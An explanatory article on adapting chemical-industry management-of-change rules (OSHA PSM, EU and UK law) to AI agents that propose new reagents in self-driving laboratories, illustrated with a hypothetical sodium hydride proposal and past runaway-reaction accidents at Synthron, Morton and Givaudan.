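# Management of change for AI agents that alter chemical reactions

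## Management of change and the AI chemistry agent

Management of change is a safety practice in the chemical industry. Before a plant alters a process, it must follow a written procedure to review and authorise the change. Laboratories where an AI system picks the experiments have a related problem, because the system can propose a new chemical as easily as a new temperature, and the new chemical may bring dangers that nobody considered when approving the original work.

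In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a laboratory sets an AI agent to raise the yield of a reaction that uses potassium carbonate, a mild base, in the solvent acetonitrile. After a few dozen runs the yield stops rising, and the agent proposes sodium hydride, a much stronger base, in another solvent, dimethylformamide (DMF). Both chemicals are in the store and the staff have handled each of them before, so a check against the stock list would find nothing wrong. But whoever reviewed the carbonate reaction had no reason to think about the hydrogen gas that sodium hydride gives off on contact with water, or about a mixture that "runs away" when heated, in the words of NOAA's *Chemical Datasheet* for sodium hydride. In a runaway, the heat of a reaction speeds the reaction up, which makes more heat.

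The proposal is also plausible. Sheng and Yang, in *Explosion Hazards of Sodium Hydride with Polar Aprotic Solvents*, note that reports of the instability of sodium hydride in DMF and similar solvents go back to the 1960s, yet four major organic chemistry journals still publish over 120 papers a year that use these combinations. If a language model is trained on that literature, its training data will contain many working procedures that use the mixture and probably far fewer warnings about it.

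### Chemistry agents and self-driving laboratories

A chemistry agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses experiments and sends them to laboratory equipment. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) describes the software as a language model inside a loop, where it can use outside tools, look up information, run code and revise its plan. When that loop also controls pumps, robots and measuring instruments, the result is a self-driving laboratory, in which machines run the experiments the software chooses and the results inform its next choice.

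*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents by the widest feedback loop they close without human intervention. The lowest of its four levels covers assistants and fixed workflows, and the second covers agents that adapt but only compute. Agents at the third level run physical experiments and respond to the results, and an agent at the fourth would set its own scientific agenda. Management of change starts to matter at the third level, where an agent's bad choice can be carried out in a physical experiment.

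*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at the University of Toronto connected to an instrument that separates and identifies the products of a reaction. Before the campaign (a series of experiments towards one stated objective), a researcher approved the objective, the measuring method, the number and size of the injections, and the samples the agent could use. Within those limits, the agent needed no further approval. In its longest stretch without a message from the researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. The agent made no chemicals itself; people had designed the reactions with its help and prepared them by hand.

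OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project in which more of the chemistry was open to change. OpenAI and the company Molecule.one linked the language model GPT-5.4 to an automated laboratory and gave it the open-ended goal of improving one of several important types of reaction. For a coupling that forms carbon–nitrogen bonds, the model suggested adding a mild oxidant called TEMPO. The laboratory ran 10,080 reactions, and the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. People chose which proposals to test and corrected the experimental plans. Their largest correction was to rule out dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) as a solvent, because they feared it could react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. So a suspect pairing of solvent and reagent, the same sort of problem as in the sodium hydride case, has already come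 up in a real project, where chemists removed it when they reviewed the plan.

### Tuning a recipe and changing the chemistry

Much of what an agent does is tuning, which means adjusting a number in a fixed recipe, such as the temperature, the reaction time or the amount of a reagent. Changing the chemistry means replacing one of the substances or the type of reaction.

The plate of reactions that Liu and colleagues' agent measured included both tuning and changes to the chemistry. It had six oxidant systems, each at four loadings from 0.5 to 4 equivalents (molecules of oxidant per molecule of starting material), plus four controls. Increasing hydrogen peroxide from 1 equivalent to 2 is tuning, but replacing it with potassium permanganate changes the chemistry, even though on the plate this is only a move from one well to another.

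The difference matters for safety because limits are established for particular mixtures. Suppose chemists have established that the carbonate reaction is safe up to 80 °C. While the substances stay the same, software can compare any proposed temperature with that limit. Once the base and solvent change, the limit no longer has a basis because it was established for a different mixture. The adiabatic temperature rise, which is how far a reaction mixture would heat up if none of the reaction's heat escaped, also depends on the mixture and its concentration, so a new reagent requires a new value.

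Even so, tuning is safe only within a range that someone has examined. Going from half an equivalent of an oxidant to four equivalents increases the amount eightfold, and a large enough change in temperature or concentration can make a safe reaction dangerous.

Optimisation software does not distinguish between changing a chemical and changing a setting such as temperature. Many self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to pick the next most informative or promising experiment. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, built an agent that sets up and supervises such searches. Its default optimiser accepts chemicals as categories to choose among and can describe each one by numerical features of its molecule, so a solvent becomes one more variable beside temperature and time. This is useful to chemists. Kumar and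 colleagues report a case in which a chemistry language model, working with people, found a suitable ligand and solvent for a previously unreported coupling within 15 runs. But if a laboratory wants a change of solvent to be handled differently from a change of temperature, people have to add that distinction.

Agents are also likely to turn to new substances when tuning stops improving the result. Möller and colleagues asked their agent to find a liquid formulation whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle within a degree of 65°. The agent reduced the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, concluded that the available reagents probably could not reach the target, and recommended changing the formulation. The recommendation was sensible, and they judge the inference correct. The agent in the sodium hydride case takes the same step.

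A wider choice of reagents can upset a recipe in less expected ways. Scientific American reported on a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which the team gave GPT-5 access to new reagents. The model tried to include as many as it could and set the volume of water to a negative number to make room. Technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway at a slightly larger total volume, which was a reasonable fix but also a second change to the recipe.

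### A baseline study, then control of every departure

The chemical industry's way of handling such departures has several parts, and the names recur throughout the subject.

**Process Safety Management (PSM)** is the US standard for processes that hold listed or flammable chemicals above set quantities. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued it in 1992 as *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*. Its stated purpose is to protect employees by preventing chemical accidents or limiting their consequences.

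**Process hazard analysis (PHA)** is a structured team study of what can go wrong in a process and what guards against it. The current text of the standard, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires at least one team member who knows the particular process and one who knows the method of study. A team must also update the analysis at least every five years.

**A hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** is one way to carry out a PHA. It originated at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries in the 1960s and rests on the principle that hazards arise when conditions deviate from what the designers intended (*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, 2026). The team goes through the process step by step and applies prompts called guide words, such as MORE, NO or OTHER THAN. For example, "add the base" becomes "add more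 base", "add no base" or "add something other than the intended base". The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and the safeguards against it.

**Management of change (MOC)** is the written procedure people use to review and authorise a proposed change to a process before making it. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* count modifications to raw materials, procedures, equipment and processing conditions as change, and list experimentation and new catalysts among its causes. Operators may move freely within the established ranges of temperature, pressure and flow, but they need a review and an approval to go outside them.

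A **replacement in kind**, meaning one that satisfies the design specification, is exempt from management of change. A new drum of the same grade of potassium carbonate would qualify. Switching to sodium hydride would not, unless the specification was so loose that it specified only "a base".

Before a new or modified process starts, a **pre-startup safety review** checks that equipment, procedures and training match what the reviewers approved. One of the platforms that Möller and colleagues used has a similar but more limited check. Its software does not start the chemistry until a technician on site has certified the physical layout of the vials.

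The PHA, perhaps in the form of a HAZOP, provides the baseline by identifying the hazards of the process as designed and the limits within which it is safe to run. After that, a replacement in kind or an adjustment within those limits can go ahead. Any other change goes through management of change, which may call for a new hazard study of the altered part. The pre-startup review then confirms that the process about to start is the one that people approved. The sodium hydride proposal would stop at management of change because it introduces a new raw material outside the specification, even though sodium hydride is already in the store.

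### How well the practice suits an agent

Management of change seems well suited to an AI chemistry agent because it addresses hazard reviews that have gone out of date. A review applies only to the process that the reviewers examined. If someone later changes that process, the signed review on file describes something the laboratory no longer does. OSHA gives a similar warning about checklists, which work well for a stable process but may miss the latest changes in one that has changed a lot. An agent whose job is to improve a reaction keeps changing it. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, a 2024 perspective article, argues more generally that safety must become a priority as self-driving laboratories widen the range of chemistry they can perform.

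Self-driving laboratories also already have some of what management of change requires. It needs approved limits, which are a written set of the substances, reaction types, amounts, conditions and equipment that someone has reviewed for a campaign. The limits that a researcher approved for Liu and colleagues' agent are an early form of these, but they don't cover the chemistry. The software refused or deferred 12 requests from the agent, for reasons such as a full instrument queue or a sample already waiting. Liu and colleagues state that these checks control which actions reach the instrument and do not assess whether a proposed experiment is hazardous.

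The doubt is mostly about pace. A plant changes its process only occasionally, so a few specialists can easily meet to review each change, but an agent may propose changes all day. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis campaign in which human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours over 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each. An agent took roughly one hour in total and ran experiments twice as fast. If one in ten of those experiments had introduced a new substance, and three people had each spent an hour reviewing each one, the reviews would have taken 48 person-hours, more than the agent saved.

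That calculation may be too pessimistic, because experiments are much more numerous than new chemistries. The 10,080 reactions in OpenAI's project compared ten oxidants across many starting materials, and the chemists had selected only four of the system's thousands of proposals for testing. One review can cover a whole family of experiments if it examines the full range in advance. OSHA's guidance similarly allows batch plants to use a single hazard analysis of a representative batch, which may cover small changes in ingredient ratios if the chemistry is documented over the full range. However, people kept the number of new chemistries low in OpenAI's project, and an agent that chose its own reagents would have no such limit unless the laboratory set one.

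Scale also matters, because a review designed for tonnes of material could be disproportionate for Liu and colleagues' plate, where each well held 0.2 millilitres. But it would be unwise to save time by accepting the agent's proposals without checking them. Möller and colleagues note that in the same catalysis campaign, a language model made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

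When approval is slow, people bypass it. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher in Liu and colleagues' paper asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly in the campaign record, without going through the approval step. Ten more injections posed no danger, but if the change had been a new base and solvent, the same shortcut would have skipped the hazard review.

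Whether management of change can serve as a model for agent-run chemistry therefore depends on two questions. The first is what stated conditions should trigger a new hazard review of a proposed change. The second is whether reviews can keep pace with the experiments, so that the laboratory doesn't sit idle waiting for approval or start working without it.

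## What the rules require, and whether they reach a laboratory

OSHA's rule on management of change, paragraph (l) of the standard (29 CFR 1910.119(l)), has five numbered clauses, and its wording has hardly changed since 1992. OSHA wrote the clauses for plants where people propose the changes, so each needs some interpretation when an AI agent proposes them. The sodium hydride proposal can serve as the test case. The standard would almost certainly not apply to a laboratory that received this proposal, but the laboratory could still choose to follow the rule, and it would then need to know what each clause involves.

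### What counts as a change

Clause (l)(1) in the eCFR requires the employer to "establish and implement written procedures" for managing changes to a process's chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and changes to surrounding facilities that affect the process. Only replacements in kind are exempt. A new base and a new solvent are changes to process chemicals, so the clause covers them.

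The first part of OSHA's draft did not mention procedures. Air Products and Chemicals objected that the draft dealt only with physical changes, and that a modified operating procedure deserved the same scrutiny as a change to the piping. OSHA agreed and added the word "procedures". This matters for an AI agent because it can change a procedure without changing the ingredients. For example, adding a base all at once instead of in portions uses the same chemicals in the same amounts, but it can release the heat much faster.

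Appendix C, the standard's nonmandatory guidance, is more specific about chemistry. Besides raw materials, catalysts and experimentation, OSHA lists new product development and changes in operating conditions "to improve yield or quality", which fairly describes the agent's purpose. The guidance makes no exception for experiments or improvements. Most of an agent's tuning would still need no review, because it stays within the established limits. The 1992 preamble calls for a thorough evaluation of any contemplated change to a process, but its discussion of paragraph (l) doesn't mention catalysts or experimentation.

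Appendix C also counts "computer program revisions" as changes to equipment. In 1992 this meant control software. Today it could reasonably include replacing the language model behind a chemistry agent or rewriting its instructions, since either might alter what the agent proposes even if the laboratory equipment stays the same. A laboratory that followed the guidance closely would therefore review these revisions as well as the changes the agent makes to reactions.

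To satisfy this first clause, a laboratory needs a written procedure and a way to notice a change before it happens. Noticing is hard in a plant, where someone may swap a part or a drum without thinking of it as a change. It should be easier with an agent, because every experiment reaches the equipment as an instruction that software can compare with the approved limits. That comparison would catch the sodium hydride but not a technician who refilled a reagent bottle with a different grade of chemical, so the procedure has to cover the people in the laboratory too.

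### Five matters to address first

Clause (l)(2) requires the procedures to ensure that five matters are addressed before any change: its technical basis, its impact on safety and health, modifications to operating procedures, the time period needed for the change, and the authorisation requirements.

The technical basis is the reason for making the change. An agent could easily write that the yield has stopped rising, that the weak base may be leaving starting material unreacted, and that a stronger base might fix this. A useful basis would also cite the runs and publications behind the claim, so that a chemist could check them. Sandia's *Management of Change* (2011), a set of training slides from the US national laboratory, recommends that managers at the appropriate level agree on the technical justification. That seems even more important when a language model writes it, because these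 models can produce a fluent justification for almost anything. A sound technical basis also does not show that the change is safe. Chemists keep publishing procedures that use sodium hydride in DMF because it often works, even though the mixture can explode.

The rule does not explain how to judge the impact on safety and health, but another part of the standard offers a starting point. Paragraph (d) lists the information that an employer must hold on each highly hazardous chemical:

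- toxicity and permissible exposure limits
- physical, reactivity and corrosivity data
- thermal and chemical stability
- the hazardous effects of accidentally mixing materials, where someone could foresee the mixing.

A reviewer could go through the same list for any new reagent. Employers may take the information from safety data sheets where the sheets contain it, but under Appendix C they must supplement the sheets with information on the process chemistry, including any runaway or overpressure hazards. So someone would have to consider sodium hydride and DMF together, at the proposed concentration and temperature, even if the agent had attached a data sheet for each.

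In a self-driving laboratory, the operating procedures include both the robot's protocol and the instructions for staff. For sodium hydride, the protocol would have to keep moisture away from a solid that the robot may never have dispensed, and the instructions would have to give staff a safe way to destroy any leftover hydride. The standard also requires procedures to cover the consequences of going outside the operating limits, how to get back within them, and who is responsible for an emergency shutdown. A laboratory might forget to assign that responsibility when experiments run overnight with nobody in the room.

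On the time period, OSHA's guidance warns that temporary changes have caused "a number of catastrophes" and tells employers to set a time limit and monitor it. Sandia's slides add that a temporary change needs the same review as a permanent one, and that the plant must be returned to exactly its original state afterwards. The rule has no exception for temporary changes, so an agent's experiments aren't exempt from review just because each may last only an hour or two. It makes more sense to set the time limit for a whole campaign than for each experiment. For example, a reviewer might approve sodium hydride for 20 runs, after which the software would remove it from the approved limits. Otherwise the approval could unintentionally carry over to a later campaign, perhaps one with a very different starting material.

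The last matter is authorisation, and the employer decides who must approve what. Paragraph (l) does not say that the approver must be human, presumably because nobody in 1992 considered the alternative. But the legal duty rests on the employer, and an agent that approved its own proposal would probably repeat any mistake it made when writing the proposal. The safest reading is that a named person must approve the change, and that the equipment should block the experiment until that person has done so.

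### Informing people and updating documents

Clause (l)(3) requires the employer to inform and train everyone whose job the change will affect, including maintenance workers and contractors, before the process starts up. Several companies wanted to limit this requirement to the employees who operate the process. OSHA refused, because maintenance or contract workers who had not heard about a change might cause an accident by doing their jobs as before.

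The same reasoning applies to a robot that runs without an operator. The person at risk from the sodium hydride may be a technician who comes in the next morning and rinses the used vials with water as usual. An automatic message might be enough for some changes. Sandia's slides suggest an email or a start-of-shift briefing when people need no training, and a check on their understanding when they do. A first campaign with a chemical that reacts violently with water surely calls for training and that check.

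OSHA's draft required staff to learn about a change "prior to its implementation", and the final rule moved that deadline to before start-up. The software could therefore accept an agent's proposal and prepare the run while staff are still learning about the change, as long as the run doesn't start until they have.

The last two clauses require the employer to update documents that a change affects. Clause (l)(4) covers process safety information, and (l)(5) covers operating procedures. Process safety information includes the process chemistry, the maximum intended inventory, the safe upper and lower limits, and an evaluation of what happens outside those limits. In the sodium hydride case, the laboratory would have to replace the 80 °C limit that its chemists set for the carbonate reaction. It would also have to update the copy that the agent's software uses, because correcting only the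 paper copy would not stop an unsafe run.

The standard also requires a pre-startup safety review when a modification to a facility is "significant enough to require a change in the process safety information". New process chemistry changes that information, but the standard defines "facility" as buildings, containers and equipment, so it is unclear whether a new recipe in the same equipment would require a review. According to Sandia's slides, non-physical changes may not need one. A laboratory would probably be wise to do a review anyway for a new reagent, since checking that the right bottle is in the right place takes only a few minutes.

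### Whether a change requires a new hazard analysis

Paragraph (l) does not require a new process hazard analysis. While OSHA was drafting the standard, a few commenters asked whether a modified facility would need one before it started up again. OSHA replied that it did not intend to require this, and that new facilities need an analysis before start-up while modified facilities go through management of change.

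The employer therefore chooses how deep the review should go. According to Appendix C, a checklist reviewed by one authorised person may be enough when the impact of a change is "minor and well understood". For a more complex or significant design change, the appendix suggests a hazard evaluation, with approvals from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The five-yearly update of the full analysis would come too late to help with a week-long campaign.

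Sandia's slides include a flowchart that shows where this choice falls in the procedure. Anyone may propose a change. If it is not a replacement in kind, the proposer fills in a form with a description, the technical basis and any time limit. Someone then decides what level of review the change needs, and a team carries out the review. The change can go ahead only after the team's questions have been answered. The flowchart gives no criteria for choosing the level of review, although the rest of the procedure depends on it.

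One exercise in the slides resembles the agent's situation. A plant makes a chemical by a reaction that gives off heat, and the plant's chemist thinks a new catalyst would increase the yield by 5%. Trainees are asked what could go wrong. One likely answer is that a better catalyst speeds up the reaction, so the same heat comes out in less time and the cooling may not keep up. A short checklist might catch this if it had a line about the rate of heat release, but would probably miss it otherwise. So the law requires some review of the change, but that review may not be good enough to find the problem.

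### How far a laboratory falls below the thresholds

The PSM standard applies in two main cases. The first is a process that involves a chemical listed in the standard's Appendix A, at or above the quantity given there. The smallest of these quantities is 100 pounds (about 45 kg), for highly toxic substances such as phosgene. The second is a process with at least 10,000 pounds (4,535.9 kg), on site in one location, of a flammable gas or of a flammable liquid with a flashpoint below 37.8 °C. The flashpoint is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite.

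The plate that Liu and colleagues' agent measured had 28 wells of 0.2 millilitres each, or 5.6 millilitres in total. If all of that were acetonitrile, which has a density of about 0.79 grams per millilitre, it would weigh about 4.4 grams:

4,535,900 g ÷ 4.4 g ≈ 1,000,000

The plate therefore holds about a millionth of the threshold quantity. Even if all 10,080 reactions in OpenAI's project had been that size and had run at once, they would have held about 1.6 kg of solvent, nearly 3,000 times less than the threshold.

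Stored chemicals can count too, because the standard's definition of a process includes storage and handling. But a 2.5-litre bottle of acetonitrile holds about 2 kg, so a laboratory would need roughly 2,300 of them in one place to reach the threshold. A robot is more likely to come under the standard because of the equipment around it. The definition treats vessels as a single process if they are connected, or if they are close enough together for a highly hazardous chemical to be involved in a release. An agent that controlled a small reactor connected to a production line could well be changing a covered process.

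The thresholds are also a poor guide to the hazard in the sodium hydride case. Acetonitrile has a flashpoint of about 2 °C, so it counts towards the 10,000 pounds. DMF has a flashpoint of about 58 °C and does not count, and Appendix A does not list sodium hydride. By the standard's coverage tests alone, the agent's proposal would look like an improvement, because it removes a flammable solvent that counts and adds two chemicals that do not. The danger comes from combining those two chemicals, and neither test covers combinations. A laboratory should therefore not use the legal thresholds, even scaled down, to decide which changes to review.

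### No sign of wider coverage

OSHA has considered revising the standard for almost 13 years. It issued a request for information in December 2013, completed a small-business review in 2016 and held a stakeholder meeting in October 2022, according to SAFTENG's *OSHA's progress in revising the PSM Standard*. Safety+Health's *Trump administration publishes its latest regulatory agenda* reports that the revision was at the pre-rule stage in the fall 2024 agenda and that OSHA later moved it to the list of long-term actions. It remained on that list in the July 3, 2026 agenda. OSHA does not expect to act on items on the list within 12 months, according to the law firm Orr & Reno (2026).

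The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, the Risk Management Program, which protects people and the environment around a plant. Its management of change section, 40 CFR 68.75, is almost the same as OSHA's paragraph (l). The program has its own list of chemicals and threshold quantities, and it generally excludes amounts used in a laboratory under the supervision of a technically qualified individual. It is unclear whether an agent working overnight counts as supervised when the responsible person is asleep at home, but this would rarely matter because laboratory quantities are usually below the thresholds.

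EPA may soon loosen its rule. The agency published a proposal on February 24, 2026 and accepted comments until May 11, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*. In August the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) expected a final rule later in the year. The dispute is mainly about amendments from 2024. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) lists those due to take effect in May 2027, which include third-party audits, backup power for monitoring equipment and analyses of safer technology, but not management of change. One aim of the proposal is to realign the rule with OSHA's standard (EPA, 2026, prepublication text). Section 68.75 already follows that standard, so the duty to manage change will probably survive in its present form. Neither agency seems likely to extend that duty to laboratories soon.

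### Rules that do apply in a laboratory

Other rules apply at any scale. In the United States, the main one is OSHA's laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450, which covers work with containers that one person can handle easily and safely. It requires each employer to have a chemical hygiene plan, a written programme for protecting laboratory workers. The plan must set out the circumstances in which an operation, procedure or activity needs prior approval from the employer or someone the employer designates.

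This prior-approval rule is the closest thing in US law to management of change for a laboratory. It is much looser than paragraph (l) because the employer decides which circumstances require approval. A plan might require it for any reagent new to a campaign, or only for a short list of well-known poisons. The simplest way to bring an agent within this rule would be to write its approved limits into the plan and require prior approval for any proposal outside them.

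The laboratory standard's second weakness is that it deals mainly with health hazards such as poisoning and cancer. It requires extra precautions for reproductive toxins, and suppliers commonly classify DMF as one. A plan that met the standard might well flag the agent's proposal, but for the solvent's toxicity rather than the risk of a runaway reaction. For hazards that no specific standard addresses, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Reports of this instability go back to the 1960s, so an employer would find it hard to argue that nobody recognised the danger.

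British and European law comes closer to what an agent needs. The UK's Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002, known as COSHH, require an employer to assess the risk before work begins and to review the assessment without delay if the work changes significantly. COSHH covers risks to health, and separate regulations on dangerous substances and explosive atmospheres impose a similar duty for fires and explosions. The EU's Chemical Agents Directive of 1998 covers both kinds of risk. Under the directive, employers must keep their assessments up to date, particularly after significant changes, and may start a new activity with hazardous chemicals only after they have assessed its risks and put the preventive measures in place.

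These duties apply even to laboratories that hold only small quantities of material. If a laboratory in Manchester or Munich had assessed only potassium carbonate in acetonitrile and let an agent switch to sodium hydride in DMF, it would probably be breaking the law, even if the reaction took place in a single well. These laws do not define what makes a change of reagent "significant", so here, too, the laboratory has to decide which changes count.

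### Whether plant rules are out of proportion

Many chemists would object that a rule written for plants is absurd at the scale of milligrams. The PSM standard exists to prevent catastrophic releases, which it defines as major uncontrolled emissions, fires or explosions that seriously endanger employees. A reaction in a well holding a fifth of a millilitre cannot cause one. If three departments had to approve every new reagent in such a well, the paperwork would take far more effort than the risk justifies.

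This objection is partly right. Each gram of sodium hydride that reacts with water gives off about a litre of hydrogen. A well might contain half a milligram, which would produce half a millilitre of gas, a harmless amount in an open plate. But the robot might draw the chemical from a 10-gram jar, which could release about 10 litres of hydrogen and enough heat to ignite it. A waste bottle may also collect the contents of hundreds of wells. The risk should therefore be judged by the largest amount that the change brings into the room, which is usually much more than the amount in the reaction.

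If the new recipe gives a better yield, someone will want to make 50 grams of the product. A large flask loses heat more slowly than a small well on a plate, so a reaction that stayed under control in the well could run away in the flask. An approval should state the scale it covers, and a larger batch should count as a new change.

These points justify some review, but not the full procedure of a chemical plant, and the rules do not demand that. The PSM standard requires a hazard analysis that is "appropriate to the complexity of the process". Appendix C anticipates that small businesses with simpler processes will use simpler methods, with fewer people and in less time. The European directive goes further and drops some of its specific requirements when the quantities present pose only a slight risk and the basic precautions are sufficient. All of these rules let the employer match the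 review to the likely consequences of the change. For the sodium hydride proposal, one experienced chemist might spend ten minutes on the size of the jar, the temperature, the waste and the choice of solvent. The same proposal for a one-litre reactor would need heat measurements and a team.

The weakness of grading is that someone has to choose the level of review before the review takes place, when the hazard may still be unknown, so a dangerous change that looks minor will get the short checklist. The choice should therefore rest on facts that are easy to establish, such as whether the substance is new to the campaign, how much of it will be in the room, and whether anyone has tested the mixture. The agent's own description of the risk should not determine the level, because an agent that has overlooked a hazard will describe the change as minor.

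## Accidents that followed unreviewed recipe changes

Dangerous changes often look minor to the people who make them. On January 31, 2006, an explosion at the Synthron plant in Morganton, North Carolina, killed one worker and injured 14 other people after managers made a batch 12% larger than usual and adjusted its solvents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007) attributes the explosion largely to those changes.

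### A batch 12% larger

Synthron made additives for paints and powder coatings by polymerisation, in which small molecules called monomers link into long chains and give off heat. The reaction ran in flammable solvent in a 1,500-gallon vessel (about 5,700 litres) and began when an operator pumped in an initiator. The heat boiled the mixture, and the vapour rose into a water-cooled condenser, turned back to liquid and drained into the vessel. The plant relied on this cycle to cool the reaction, which was safe only while the condenser could liquefy the vapour as fast as it formed.

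A customer had ordered 12% more of one additive than a standard batch would produce. Two half-size batches would have taken more time and effort, so the plant superintendent scaled up the recipe to make the whole order at once. Under the recipe, operators loaded some of the monomer with the solvent, started the reaction, and then slowly fed in the rest of the monomer. The superintendent put almost all of the extra monomer into the first load.

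The recipe called for roughly equal amounts of an aliphatic solvent that boils at 81 °C and an aromatic one that boils at 111 °C. The plant also didn't have enough of the aliphatic solvent, so the superintendent and the plant manager replaced half of the shortfall with the aromatic one and left out the other half.

| | Compared with the standard recipe |
|---|---|
| **What the managers changed** | |
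| Monomer in the whole batch | 12% more |
| Aliphatic solvent | 12% less |
| Aromatic solvent | 6% more |
| **What resulted in the reactor** | |
| Monomer present at the start | 45% more |
| Monomer concentration | 27% higher |
| Boiling point | almost 5 °C higher |
| Maximum heat output | at least 2.3 times as high |

The 12% increase in total monomer became a 45% increase in the first load because all the extra monomer went into that load. The percentages imply that the first load normally held roughly a quarter of the monomer. If a standard batch used 100 units, with 27 in the first load, adding 12 units to that load would bring it to 39, about 45% more. The concentration rose by less than 45% because the extra monomer also made the mixture larger.

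The boiling point rose because the mixture contained less of the lowest-boiling solvent and more monomer, which boils at 147 °C. The reaction ran at the boiling point, so it now ran hotter.

The extra monomer alone would have raised the heat output by 45%. But a hotter or more concentrated mixture also reacts faster, which multiplies the effect of the added monomer. At the peak, each kilogram of monomer was giving off heat about 1.6 times as fast as usual (2.3 divided by 1.45). The total heat output was more than the condenser could remove. Scale and rust had built up on the condenser's water side over 30 years of service, probably cutting its capacity by at least a quarter, and the plant had no record of its original capacity.

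Once the condenser could not condense the vapour as fast as it formed, the pressure rose. Higher pressure raises the boiling point, so the mixture became even hotter and reacted faster. The senior operator had been watching the returning solvent through a small window, and the flow had looked normal. Several minutes later he heard a loud hiss and saw vapour escaping from the reactor's hatch. Operators had long closed this hatch with only four of its 18 clamps, because the reactor normally ran close to atmospheric pressure. He left the building, went back in wearing a respirator to turn on the emergency cooling water, and came out less than 30 seconds before the vapour exploded. The explosion injured the employees who had gathered outside a doorway, and a maintenance supervisor on the lower level died of his burns five days later.

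None of the managers' changes introduced a new substance, so a rule that covered only new chemicals would not have applied to any of them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board advises companies that work with reactive chemistry to control the quantities, proportions and order of the ingredients, as well as the temperature.

### A correct answer to too narrow a question

The plant chemist at Synthron, who had been there for three weeks, reviewed part of the change. The managers asked about the new solvent quantities, and the chemist estimated that the boiling point of the solvent mixture would rise by about 1 °C, which would hardly matter.

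That estimate was probably reasonable. A crude average of the two solvents' boiling points, weighted by the amount of each, gives a rise of about 1.4 °C. The rise of almost 5 °C that investigators measured on laboratory mixtures was for the whole mixture, including the extra monomer. Nobody had asked about the monomer, and neither the chemist nor the managers recognised what it would do to the reaction.

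The sodium hydride proposal could pass in the same way. A chemist asked only about the solvent might reply that DMF is a common choice for this kind of reaction, and another asked only about the base might reply that laboratories use sodium hydride routinely. Both would be right, but the laboratory would have two approvals for a mixture that can explode. A reviewer needs to see the whole proposed recipe beside the approved one, especially when the question comes from an agent that may have overlooked the hazard.

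Synthron also had nothing to compare the new recipe with. It had never formally reviewed the hazards of its reactor operations, and the previous plant manager had set batch sizes by increasing them until the condenser was close to its limit. The new manager, the superintendent and the vice president had each been in their jobs for nine months or less, and none had made polymers before. The parent company could measure the heat of reactions at its European sites but had not done so for Synthron.

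A structured study would at least have prompted someone to ask what changing the recipe could do. The University of Michigan's *Safety Module 2b*, a teaching exercise, asks students to do a HAZOP of the Synthron reactor. Its listed deviations include a composition other than usual, caused by changing the recipe or feeding everything in at once.

### Changes spread over several years

Morton International's plant in Paterson, New Jersey, made its changes years apart. The plant produced Yellow 96, a dye for tinting fuel, by heating two chemicals together. Tests in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* showed that the reaction that makes the dye starts to give off heat at 38 °C, and that the dye itself begins to decompose at 195 °C, releasing more heat and a lot of gas. Operators ran the process at up to 153 °C and controlled the temperature with hand-operated steam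 and water valves.

Morton's researchers in England had added one of the ingredients, ortho-nitrochlorobenzene, in four equal portions and let the reaction subside after each. In late 1989 the Paterson researchers decided to load everything at the start to reduce workers' exposure to this toxic ingredient. Morton did not take into account that this put all the material for a runaway reaction in the vessel from the beginning.

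In 1996 Morton's plant moved production from 1,000-gallon vessels to 2,000-gallon ones, to reduce colour contamination between dyes, and made each batch about 9% larger. Together these changes reduced the cooling surface per gallon of mixture by about 10%. Both met the definition of a change in Morton's management of change procedure, but nobody used the procedure. Staff crossed out the old quantities on the batch sheet and wrote in the new ones, but the sheet still specified a 1,000-gallon vessel.

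Before the move, the temperature had gone out of range in 5 of 25 batches. Afterwards it did so in 3 of the next 6. With so few batches the increase could be due to chance, but during one batch an operator also noted on the sheet that the cooling water was "of no use". Supervisors who knew about the high temperatures considered them a threat to the dye's quality but not a danger. On April 8, 1998, the operators started a batch too warm, left the steam on too long and turned on the cooling water too late. The reaction ran away, and the explosion injured nine workers. Those mistakes set off the accident, but the earlier changes had made them harder to recover from.

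The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a change review in 1996 would probably have given Morton another opportunity to discover the hazard, but this may be optimistic. A team had carried out a process hazard analysis only the year before and had recorded "Not Applicable" when asked what would happen in a runaway reaction. Its members had not seen the English research, which mentioned the decomposition and recommended further tests, although someone had faxed the recommendations to Paterson in 1989. Reviewers who relied on the same file in 1996 might well have reached the same answer, unless they had also looked at the temperature charts.

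In November 2024 a reactor exploded at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), the plant's change review before installing the reactor had identified the need for a process hazard analysis. Staff then skipped the analysis because the design was a copy of an existing reactor. But the plant had no record of how the existing reactor's pressure relief system had been sized. In the accident, a vent valve stuck shut and the sugar in the new reactor began to decompose. The relief system would have needed to be about four times larger to prevent the explosion.

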